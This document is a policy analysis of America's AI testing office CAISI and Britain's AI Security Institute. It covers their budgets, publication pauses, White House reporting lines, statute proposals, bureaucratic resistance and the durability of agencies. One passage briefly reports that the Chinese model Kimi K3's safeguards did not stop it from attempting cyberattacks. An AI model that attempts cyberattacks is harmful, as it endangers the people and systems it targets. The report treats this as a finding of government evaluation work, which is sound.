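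Both assessments cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so other researchers could have tested them anyway. The pause matters more for American models that companies keep on their own servers, because before release outsiders depend on the developer or the government to tell them what those models can do. Officials have reason to be cautious, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. But they could leave out the method and still publish the result, as the two institutes did in July when they reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks.

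Khanna complained about a different gap, citing press reports that CAISI's recent assessments of Chinese models leave out whether the models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to study that question and publish its findings "as appropriate", so Commerce can decide not to publish them. Some Republicans value the public reports too. In a June letter, Republican Senator Budd's office praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

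CAISI's advice seems to have had little influence on the summer's main decision. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on what Anthropic's models could do, and that his office seems to have tested them days before Lutnick's export-control letter. But it reports that people with access to Trump made the decision. The June order also gave the NSA, not CAISI, the power to designate covered models. NDTV noted that the White House did not name CAISI among the participants in Gold Eagle, a programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws. CAISI has some part in the framework for testing models before release, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how large that part is.

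### Closer to the White House

By October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". This section uses the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that closely match those Lutnick set in 2025.

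The more important change was in who CAISI's officials report to. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Lutnick had six months earlier invited both men to help manage CAISI, at about the time Burns left. In November, two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement, and neither account establishes that anyone had moved.

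A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with Commerce. Supporters also argue that CAISI could gain influence and money if its leaders worked near the president, which is plausible because officials largely ignored it over the summer. Critics told AP that the White House might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. CAISI was never legally independent, although AP calls it "an independent division" of Commerce. It did have some distance from the president's staff, and its technical experts could record an unwelcome result before a political adviser saw it.

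An informal reporting line is also fragile. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that the White House replaced Cairncross in November with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. CAISI's officials would thus have lost one of their two new supervisors within weeks.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

Britain's body started much closer to the head of government. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, and in June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which had used outside experts and direct access to the prime minister to buy vaccines quickly.

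Hogarth used this access mainly to hire. He later wrote that the department had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The government let him offer technical staff much more than normal civil service pay, and he recruited from universities and AI companies. His advisory board included the prominent AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Paul Christiano, who moved to the American institute the next year. In September the body Hogarth led became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

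On 2 November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed as chair and the staff continued the same work. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. By the time Sunak lost the July 2024 election, the institute had a team, a budget line and a place in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

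The new Labour government kept Britain's AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons rather than bias or free speech. The United States made a similar change four months later, but Britain also gave its institute a larger role in national security work, and the British institute's budget was already several times larger than that of its American counterpart.

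The institute has no statutory basis and cannot make a company hand over a model. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not let it test their models before release, despite promises they had made to Sunak. By the end of that year it had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers, but by July 2026 the institute still had no regulatory powers.

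The institute also kept its link to the prime minister after Hogarth's original job ended. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became interim director in September 2025. In Washington, by contrast, officials planned to bring CAISI closer to the president by taking three senior people out of a small team.

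### Why the British office is stronger

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan | About £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times CAISI's |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five American developers | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Reports on model reviews reportedly paused in June 2026, with some exceptions | Regular reports and free testing software |
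| Leadership | NIST's director, as acting head | Interim director from September 2025 |
| Statute | None | None |

Published comparisons of the US and British budgets differ because they count CAISI's money differently. AP puts the British institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. AP counts only the $10 million from Congress. Transformer adds $5 million, half of a loan that CAISI is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, about $80 million and just under $90 million.

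The British institute's funding seems to help it find more weaknesses in models. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. This evidence is limited, because companies choose what to include in these documents, and CAISI may have found flaws that it or the developer kept confidential. Anthropic did credit CAISI's researchers with testing Fable 5's safeguards in June. Still, a larger team can spend longer on each model, and the British institute has built up its team over three years, while CAISI lost two directors in one spring and summer.

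Britain's early spending, its freedom over pay, and steady support from prime ministers of both parties are more likely causes of the difference than the lack of a statute, since neither office has one. The politics are also easier in Britain, where a harsh report rarely threatens a large domestic employer. The leading developers are foreign, except for Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. American officials have to weigh a harsh report against the interests of companies whose leaders have direct access to the president.

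### Proposals to give CAISI a statute

Members of Congress have drafted several proposals to establish CAISI in law. The proposals differ on its budget, its place in the government and whether it should have any power over companies.

| Proposal | Money | Place in government | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | NIST, with a study of moving it | None; testing stays voluntary |
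| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | Commerce, outside NIST | Must hire an auditor licensed by CAISI |
| Framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology | Not fixed | Existing CAISI | Must submit models for evaluation before release |

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, is the most modest proposal. It would write CAISI's present duties into law so that a later commerce secretary could not abolish CAISI by announcement. Some members wanted more money, but a procedural rule kept them from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the committee that controls spending.

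The Great American AI Act is a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the two House members who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore its recommendations. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST, although MeriTalk reports that Obernolte has called for making it a permanent unit there. The draft stalled mainly because of a separate clause that would override state AI laws. If it passed, it would only authorise the $100 million, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

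By August 2026 OpenAI had joined those asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, AP reported. Its request carries some weight because it knows what the testing involves. But a large developer can afford testing more easily than a small one, and may prefer one federal tester to many state regulators. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster technological development, argues that the government could properly fund CAISI for the price of one F-35A fighter. It suggests that Congress increase the 2027 appropriation, and that Commerce meanwhile move money from elsewhere in NIST or from a departmental reserve.

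Some groups that want less regulation also support government testing. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists assessing AI for national security among the tasks that only the federal government can do. It also recommends that officials study where AI is heading so that they can remove rules that would get in its way. The harder disagreement is over whether CAISI should be able to require anything of companies.

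The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The think tank objects that the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity. At the pace of releases in the spring of 2026, an understaffed CAISI would have had to finish a review about every two weeks or allow models to be released untested. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also launch when the testers were busiest.

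Giving CAISI the power to block a release would close that gap but might reduce its access. Developers now show it unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them. If it could, their lawyers would probably decide what its staff saw, and Congress would have to give it powers to demand documents and access. Another problem, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn told AP, is that the government's role is unclear if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it pays but could not dismiss CAISI if the law required testing.

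Others object to housing CAISI in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote business. Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, so it could probably test AI models for dangerous abilities better, but it might publish even less.

A statute would also do more to protect the office's existence than its work. Congress passed a law in 2018 creating CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks. The Trump administration has since cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal think tank. A law that only made CAISI permanent would not have prevented Burns's removal or the pause in publication. Congress could instead require CAISI to publish an unclassified summary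 of every evaluation within a fixed time, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Officials might still withhold a summary, but they would be breaking the law, and members of Congress would know which report to ask for.

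## Bureaucratic resistance and failure to carry out orders

If Congress required CAISI to publish every evaluation and one report never appeared, the staff might have opposed publication, or there might have been too few of them to write the report. The Trump administration has tended to suspect opposition when officials fall short, which is partly why it has made about 8,000 policy officials easier to dismiss. Studies of earlier AI orders point more often to understaffing and vague instructions.

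Bureaucratic resistance is deliberate action or inaction by officials to stop, slow or change an instruction from their political superiors. The term applies only when there is an instruction and the officials are able to follow it. David Sacks's calls to Trump in May 2026 do not qualify, because Trump had not yet signed the order on frontier models. Orders can also go undone for four other reasons.

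| Cause | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Officials could comply but choose not to | An analyst holds back a draft rule until the secretary loses interest | Persuade the officials or replace them |
| Too little staff or money | Officials lack the people, skills or time | A small testing office receives six new models at once | Hire, fund or extend the deadline |
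| Unclear instructions | Officials cannot tell what applies to them | An order covers "agencies" without listing them | Rewrite the instruction |
| Legal duty | A statute forbids the step or requires another one first | An agency must take public comments before a rule binds | Follow the procedure or ask Congress to change it |
| Rivalry between agencies | Two agencies want the same task, or each leaves it to the other | The Treasury and the national cyber director compete over software flaws | The president or his chief of staff decides |

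Failures to carry out orders need different remedies depending on their cause, so a president who misreads the cause can make things worse. Dismissing an official who missed a deadline for lack of staff, for example, leaves the agency with even fewer people to meet the next one. The causes can also overlap, as when an agency loses a dispute with a rival over who should lead and then resists by holding back its help.

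Legal duty is the hardest reason for not carrying out an order to distinguish from resistance, because officials and their superiors may disagree about what the law requires. Federal law forbids managers to punish most federal employees for refusing an order that would make them break the law. Alex Hemmer's article *Civil Servant Suits* argues that officials rarely use this right and that courts could let them use it to challenge orders of doubtful legality. Immigration officers tested this idea by suing over President Obama's 2012 policy of not deporting many people who had arrived as children, arguing that a statute required them to begin deportation proceedings. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the officers were right. Hemmer accepts that such suits could let courts review almost any order that depends on civil servants, but he thinks critics overstate the danger.

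Refusing an order on legal grounds has become riskier since February 2025, when Trump ordered that his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law bind executive-branch staff. An official who calls an order unlawful may now be violating the February order as well.

### The forms resistance takes

In *Working, Shirking and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates divided officials' behaviour into three kinds. In their terms, officials work when they put effort into a policy, shirk when they hold effort back, whether from laziness or dislike of the policy, and commit sabotage when they put effort into making it fail. To find out what drives the choice, Brehm and Gates combined computer simulations with surveys, observational studies and performance records of federal, state and local employees, including social workers and police officers.

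In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, John Brehm and Scott Gates found that most officials did their jobs, and that their own preferences and those of their colleagues influenced them more than supervisors did. If that is right, a president who wants compliance gains more from recruiting people who believe in the job than from watching them closely. But much of the evidence came from routine work such as police patrols, so it applies less well to a few specialists handling a disputed national policy.

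Jennifer Nou, a law professor, studied the more political kind. In 2016 she published a catalogue of tactics that civil servants had used to defy their superiors, in both good and bad faith, according to Legal History Blog's *A History of Bureaucratic Resistance* (2016). The main forms of resistance differ in how easily a superior can detect them:

- **Argument.** Officials write memos against a proposal. Before a decision this is ordinary advice. It becomes resistance when they keep reopening a settled question to prevent action.
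- **Delay.** Officials ask for another study or another legal review. This is hard to detect, because an overworked office behaves in the same way.
- **Leaking.** Officials give a document to reporters so that opponents can organise. The leaker may also be a political appointee who is losing an internal dispute.
- **Refusal.** Officials openly decline to act, which puts their jobs at risk.
- **Resignation.** Officials leave in protest. They can no longer slow the policy from inside, but their departure may alert Congress and the public.

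In *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019), Nou argues that resistance was not new, but that under Trump civil servants began to defy directives publicly and in their official capacity, despite strong norms against it. She considers an ideal in which political appointees consult career staff before deciding, and staff then normally carry out the decision. By that standard, an appointee who never asks for advice has a weaker claim to the staff's loyalty. The standard is hard to apply, though, because officials who lose an argument can easily persuade themselves that nobody listened.

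### What agencies did with earlier AI orders

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines whether the government carried out 45 actions required by three federal measures on AI. Two of the measures were executive orders from Trump's first term, 13859 of February 2019 on American leadership in AI and 13960 of December 2020 on the government's own use of it. The third was the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020. In the autumn of 2022 the researchers searched public sources for evidence of each action.

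The researchers could verify that 11 actions were done. They found that agencies had missed seven, and they could not establish what had happened with the other 26. The paper also puts the verified share at 27 per cent, which would be 12 of these 44 actions, so the 11 may be an error. The 26 unverified actions are not evidence of disobedience, because many of the requirements had no deadline or did not call for a public record.

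The evidence that agencies failed to carry out orders is stronger for two publication requirements. Order 13859 told agencies with regulatory powers to post plans for how they would approach AI. About 18 months after the deadline, five of the 41 agencies that researchers thought the order probably covered had posted plans. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI. Order 13960 told agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use AI, 23 had no inventory.

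Some gaps look more like confusion than concealment. Customs and Border Protection, for example, describes its facial recognition system on a public website, but the system was missing from its department's inventory. The orders were also vague about whom they covered. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee which agencies had to publish plans and received no answer. The White House budget office issued the guidance for those plans about 16 months late.

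Lawrence and colleagues blame shortages of expertise, staff and leadership, made worse by this vagueness, but they do not rule out other causes. Trump signed order 13960 six weeks before he left office, and officials may have expected his successor to lose interest in it. After the researchers first released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Transportation Department, posted an inventory or an explanation. Some may already have been working on one. But if an agency posted its document because of public criticism, it could probably have written it earlier and had given it low priority, which is a kind of unwillingness even if nobody at the agency opposed the order.

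Congress did no better than the president at getting agencies to meet deadlines. Agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act but met some of those in the president's orders. They need staff and supervision to carry out a statute just as much as to carry out an order.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories again in December 2023. Of the 23 large agencies it examined, 20 had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but 15 of those 20 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Agencies had started to comply but often did so badly, which is more consistent with weak capacity than with defiance.

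GAO's September 2024 review of President Biden's order 14110 was much more favourable. GAO examined 13 early requirements on managing AI and hiring specialists, and found that the responsible offices had fulfilled all of them. Many of these tasks were easy to check, such as setting up a task force on hiring. They fell mainly on a few central offices, and the president who had ordered them was still in office. Biden's officials also required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer (Stanford HAI, 2025), which gave the White House a named person to press. The two GAO reviews covered different tasks, so comparing them does not prove that follow-up made the difference, but follow-up is a more likely explanation than a sudden change in officials' attitudes.

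### Does it matter whether officials agree with the president?

In *Executive orders are not always effective* (2014), the political scientist Joshua Kennedy studied executive orders on all subjects, using data on ten agencies from 1989 to 2011. He counted an agency as responding if it published a final rule that cited the order, and estimated the chance of a response to a typical order at just under 2.5 per cent.

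| What the order did | Chance that the agency issued a rule |
|---|---|
| Typical order | Just under 2.5% |
| Named the agency | About 8.5% |
| Asked for a formal rule | About 35% |
| Did both | Over 67% |

The first figure does not measure disobedience, because many orders, such as those that create advisory committees, do not call for a rule. The rise to 67 per cent is more informative, since it suggests that a president gets much more compliance by saying who must do what. About a third of the clearest orders still produced no rule, though some agencies may have responded in ways that Kennedy did not count.

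Kennedy then tested whether politics explained the rest. Conservative and liberal agencies responded about equally to presidents of either party. Agencies responded less when their head disagreed with the president and when political appointees made up a larger share of their staff. Kennedy suggests that appointees may manage less competently, but he did not test this. If unwillingness did reduce compliance in his data, it seems to have come more from agency heads, most of whom presidents choose, than from career staff.

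A later study by Kennedy and Rudalevige, covering 103 orders from 1988 to 2004, gives more support to the view that agencies resist. It found that agencies responded better when instructions were specific and when they had the capacity to comply. Agencies with more legal protection from the president responded less to orders that the White House had written without them. The more likely reason is that they could ignore orders they had not helped to write. If those orders had simply been less practical, other agencies should have struggled with them too. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, few agencies still have legal protection from the president.

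Unlike those two studies, *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) tracked individual officials, by matching federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. It found that political appointees changed with each president but career staff did not. It also compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other party. An earlier version of the paper reports that cost overruns on an officer's contracts were 8 per cent higher than the average overrun when the president was from the other party. If the average overrun were $100,000, theirs would be about $108,000.

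Because the comparison follows the same people, a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the effect. The researchers think the officers were less motivated, which Brehm and Gates would call shirking rather than sabotage. The effect is real but small, and buying goods is very different from testing frontier models. A threat of dismissal might frighten a discouraged official into working harder, or it might discourage him further.

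### Staff losses at BIS, CISA and NIST

Several senior officials left BIS in 2025 and early 2026. In the spring of 2025, the administration pushed out Matthew Borman, who had been one of the most influential people in export control for decades. Dan Clutch, a former acting head of export enforcement, moved to the machinery maker Caterpillar that August, and Kevin Kurland left in December after 28 years. In January 2026, Elizabeth Cannon resigned as head of the BIS office that had barred nearly all Chinese cars from the American market. Unnamed sources quoted in *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026) said that she would otherwise have been reassigned and that a political appointee would take over.

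Cannon's office had looked inactive before she left. Commerce had dropped a plan to restrict Chinese drones, and a rule on Chinese trucks was on hold. The office was apparently doing what its superiors wanted rather than dragging its feet, since the administration had paused many measures against China to protect a trade truce. Freifeld and Shepardson do not report that any of the four disobeyed an instruction. A BIS spokesperson said the staffing changes would strengthen the office. But the agency lost people who knew how to write and defend export rules, and within five months Lutnick was using against Anthropic a power that Commerce had never used before.

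The cuts at CISA removed roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff. According to CIO Dive, Trump's June 2026 order then gave CISA the added tasks of directing other agencies to use AI to secure their networks and encouraging operators of critical infrastructure to do the same. Trump put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was among the Treasury's "core competencies". He said the cuts to cybersecurity agencies were "coming home to roost".

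CISA would have been the natural choice for the clearinghouse, so he may be right that the cuts ruled it out. But Treasury Secretary Bessent had more influence with Trump than CISA's leaders did, and could have won the job even if CISA had been fully staffed. The cause of the August delay is also unclear. Officials were still deciding what CISA and NIST would do in the reviews of frontier models after the framework was supposedly complete, and thin staffing, vague wording in the order and rivalry with the Treasury could each explain why.

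NIST dismissed some recently hired staff in 2025. Others left through the Deferred Resignation Program, which offered most federal employees months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. CAISI itself lost two directors in 2026.

Even when an agency refills the jobs, it can take longer to carry out an order because the new staff may have less experience. Across the whole government, the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group, matched 20,557 people who left through the deferred resignation programme with someone hired into similar work by June 2026. The new General Schedule employees started 1.4 pay grades lower on average, and about 63 per cent of the new hires had never worked for the federal government, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* (2026).

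### Has anyone resisted frontier AI policy?

There does not seem to be a well-documented public case of a career official deliberately blocking or slowing a federal decision on frontier AI. This absence is weak evidence that none has done so, because delay leaves little trace and an official who resists quietly has good reason to blame the workload.

The closest thing to a case of defiance is CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it published after officials had reportedly told it to pause such reports. Its superiors probably allowed the publication, because examining Chinese models was one of CAISI's tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan.

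Leaks are more common. Reporters obtained the draft of Trump's order in May and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June. The leakers may have wanted to stop the policy, but nobody has publicly identified them. People who were not career officials had also handled both documents, and political appointees and companies had at least as much reason to leak them.

BIS's failure to finish Biden's reporting rule is not a good example either, because Trump rescinded the underlying order while the rule was still pending.

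### Making policy staff easier to dismiss

The administration nevertheless treats resistance as a general problem, and has created a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, to address it. Most career employees are entitled to notice before the government dismisses them, and can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The new category removes these rights from career staff in jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character".

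Trump first created Schedule Policy/Career as Schedule F in October 2020, and Biden revoked it three months later. Trump restored it under its present name on his first day back in office. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the detailed rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March, according to COSSA's *OPM Final Rule Expands Excepted Service, Raises Workforce Concerns* (2026). The rule cancelled protections that OPM had adopted under Biden in 2024. Under the rule, the president chooses the jobs and does not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that this may make the choices harder to challenge in court.

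Trump ordered the first positions moved into Schedule Policy/Career on 3 June 2026, the day after he signed his order on frontier AI. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the 229-page appendix to the 3 June order, covering about 8,000 employees. OPM had originally estimated 50,000. Its director, Scott Kupor, who now also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, said that 97 per cent of the positions were at or above the top grade of the government's main pay scale. Agencies had seven days to move the positions.

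The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists export policy analysts and their supervisors at the Commerce Department's BIS, the sort of staff who would help decide whether an AI model needs an export licence. The order also lists several kinds of policy adviser at NIST but no scientists or engineers there, so most of CAISI's testers are probably unaffected. It does not state whether any of the advisers work for CAISI.

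More staff may be affected. Heckman (2026) reports in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that by August the department was looking for more positions to convert, and that an employee there said the effort was "moving relatively fast". Four unions and advocacy groups have led lawsuits against the category, disputing how broadly the president may define policy jobs and whether he can remove employees' existing protections without a hearing. No court appears to have blocked the category so far.

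The main argument for the category is that voters elect the president and cannot hold him responsible for a policy that his own staff refuse to carry out. According to OPM's rule, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026), Trump has concluded that "policy resistance is a significant problem". In the June order he cites surveys in which only about two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter believed they could remove a seriously poor performer. Those figures support making dismissal easier, but they do not measure how many officials resist policy, since obstructing an order is a different problem from doing a job badly.

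Research on compliance only partly supports the argument. Spenkuch and colleagues found that officials perform somewhat worse under a president they disagree with. But Kennedy found no effect of an agency's general politics on compliance, and found that agencies with more political appointees complied less. The reclassified employees keep their career status, and the order requires agencies to hire for these posts based on merit, not political affiliation. If managers respect that requirement, the new category may avoid some of the problems Kennedy found. However, managers who can dismiss staff at will can also dismiss them for their politics, and the staff will have few ways to prove it.

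Critics say the category includes jobs outside policymaking. Nick Bednar, a law professor, found that many of the listed jobs concern procurement, personnel and budgets, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had listed epidemiologists. He expects the administration to add more junior staff if it wins in court with this narrower group. The statute's exception is for jobs with a policy character, and ordinary office management seems a poor fit, even though control over managers helps a president get orders carried out.

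They also worry about whistleblowers. Complaints from employees in policy positions now go to the general counsel of the employee's own agency instead of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation, according to Defense One (2026). OPM answers that retaliation is still forbidden and that agencies will enforce the ban themselves. A BIS analyst in such a position who accuses Commerce's leaders of misconduct would therefore rely on a lawyer who works for those leaders. The analyst would also depend on the department's own rules for protection when refusing an unlawful order, because the statutory protection excludes policy positions.

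The Contrarian's *The Trump Administration’s March to the Spoils System* raises the most serious objection for AI policy, that employees who fear for their jobs will be less inclined to present inconvenient facts. In the delegation model, this means the agency's aims move closer to the president's, but its knowledge reaches him less reliably. This is still a prediction, because the change is only months old. Bednar suggests watching for sudden, unexplained dismissals, but silence would be harder to detect. If an export analyst doubts that a jailbreak justifies shutting down a model but doesn't say so, the commerce secretary may never learn of the doubt.

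## Which AI policies survive a change of government

President Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. That ended companies' duty to report their largest training runs, but much of what the order had started continued. Agencies kept the chief AI officers that Biden had required, and academic researchers could still apply for computing time through a programme that began under the order.

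A policy is durable to the extent that it keeps working after the people who made it lose office or interest. It has a text, usually an organisation to carry it out, a budget, and an effect on what people do, and any of these can outlast the others. In 2025 Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary body, put almost all of AmeriCorps' staff on leave and ordered an end to almost half of its grants, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*. The statute under which AmeriCorps runs community service programmes stayed in force, but much of the work stopped. By contrast, the chief AI officers stayed after the order that required them was no longer in force.

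It can be hard to tell whether an organisation has survived. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ended if it no longer exists in law but its former staff do the same work in a new body. In June 2025, the commerce secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute and changed its mission. On a strict view this ended the institute, but on a looser view it survives, because the renamed body still tests models.

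### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major reforms after Congress passed them, in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and government procurement. He argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the agencies, committees and interest groups that ran the old policy and people then invest in the new one.

Airline deregulation is his clearest success. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airline could fly which route and what it could charge. Congress phased out those powers and closed the board at the end of 1984. New airlines entered the market, and the older ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Many airlines later went bankrupt, but the survivors had spent heavily on the new system, and those that wanted protection could no longer ask the board for it.

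The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was less durable. It cut tax rates and closed many loopholes, but the same committees still wrote the tax code and the same lobbyists still visited them. Within a few years Congress was adding new tax breaks.

*How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes Patashnik's subject as reforms made for the general public, without the backing of powerful interest groups and often against the wishes of some of them. Safety rules for frontier AI fit that description well, because almost everyone benefits if they prevent a disaster, but a few large companies bear most of the cost.

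If Patashnik is right, Biden's reporting duty was weak from the start. Companies sent their reports to the Commerce Department in confidence, so no insurer, customer or researcher came to depend on them. A rule requiring outside audits might last longer, because audit firms would hire staff for the work and lobby to keep it. Their lobbying would help the rule survive even if the audits were of little use, which is a drawback of relying on interest groups.

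*How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on referendums, also reports no sign that policies build their own support. The explanation that best fits the data is that results last because political interest fades after the vote and few people keep trying to change them. Interest in AI policy, however, has grown every year since 2023, so an AI measure probably needs active defenders to last.

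### How long agencies, programmes and orders last

The best figures on how long American agencies last come from David Lewis's *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004). He listed the administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory commissions. Of 423 agencies, 250 (59 per cent) had ended before 1998, and the median agency lasted ten years. When an agency ended, the government usually moved its functions elsewhere, so his figures measure how long organisations last rather than how long policies do.

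Herbert Kaufman's earlier count, which found only 27 endings among 421 agencies, understated how often agencies end. It included only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so it missed any that Congress or a president created and abolished in between.

Lewis's estimates imply that agencies created by statute typically last about 1.6 times as long as otherwise similar agencies created by the executive. This figure comes from a model of the natural logarithm of an agency's lifetime, in which the coefficient for creation by statute is 0.49, and *e* to the power 0.49 is about 1.6.

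| Feature of the agency | Coefficient | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Regulates | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| Limit on leaders from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| Meant to be temporary | −1.50 | 0.2 |

Lewis estimates that a regulatory agency has about a 48 per cent chance of surviving 50 years, against 25 per cent for other agencies. He reports that a statute adds 10 to 15 percentage points to an agency's chance of surviving 15 years and 20 to 30 points at 50 years. The 50-year range looks too high, because his printed coefficient implies a gap of at most about 14 points at any age.

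Lewis argues that Congress closes agencies whose policies it dislikes. When the president has little control over an agency, its policies change less from one administration to the next and stay closer to what Congress wants. That limit on presidential control depended partly on protection from dismissal, which the Supreme Court removed in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Fixed terms and party limits would therefore probably help a new AI commission less than they helped the agencies in Lewis's data.

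Elections also affect whether agencies survive. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The rate for agencies created by statute was about half that for agencies created by the executive. An agency's hazard rate rose by about 67 per cent when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created, and it roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress.

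The US AI Safety Institute faced all of these risks in 2025, since it had no statute, the new president came from the other party, and Republicans controlled Congress. Multiplying the last two effects gives a hazard of closure about 3.3 times what it would have been under a president of the same party and a divided government. The institute survived with a new name and mission. Britain's institute also did better than past experience would suggest. Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close executive agencies their predecessors had founded, whether or not those agencies met their targets.

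The risk that an agency would be closed peaked about five years after its creation and then fell, in the data used by *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004). Carpenter and Lewis reasoned that a new agency may turn out disloyal or incompetent, but closing one is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait for evidence, which tends to come from rare events such as a scandal. The risk was lower under divided government and, more surprisingly, when the budget deficit was high, perhaps because closing an agency costs money at first. Counting from November 2023, CAISI turns five in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. An average over hundreds of agencies is a poor forecast for one small office, but CAISI's supporters have reason to seek a statute before then.

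The main study of budgets is by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who examined all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found programmes were often cut, changed or eliminated, and more often after control of Congress passed from one party to the other. Eliminations spiked in the first year of Reagan's presidency. Congress's original approval thus gives a programme limited protection from a later Congress with different priorities.

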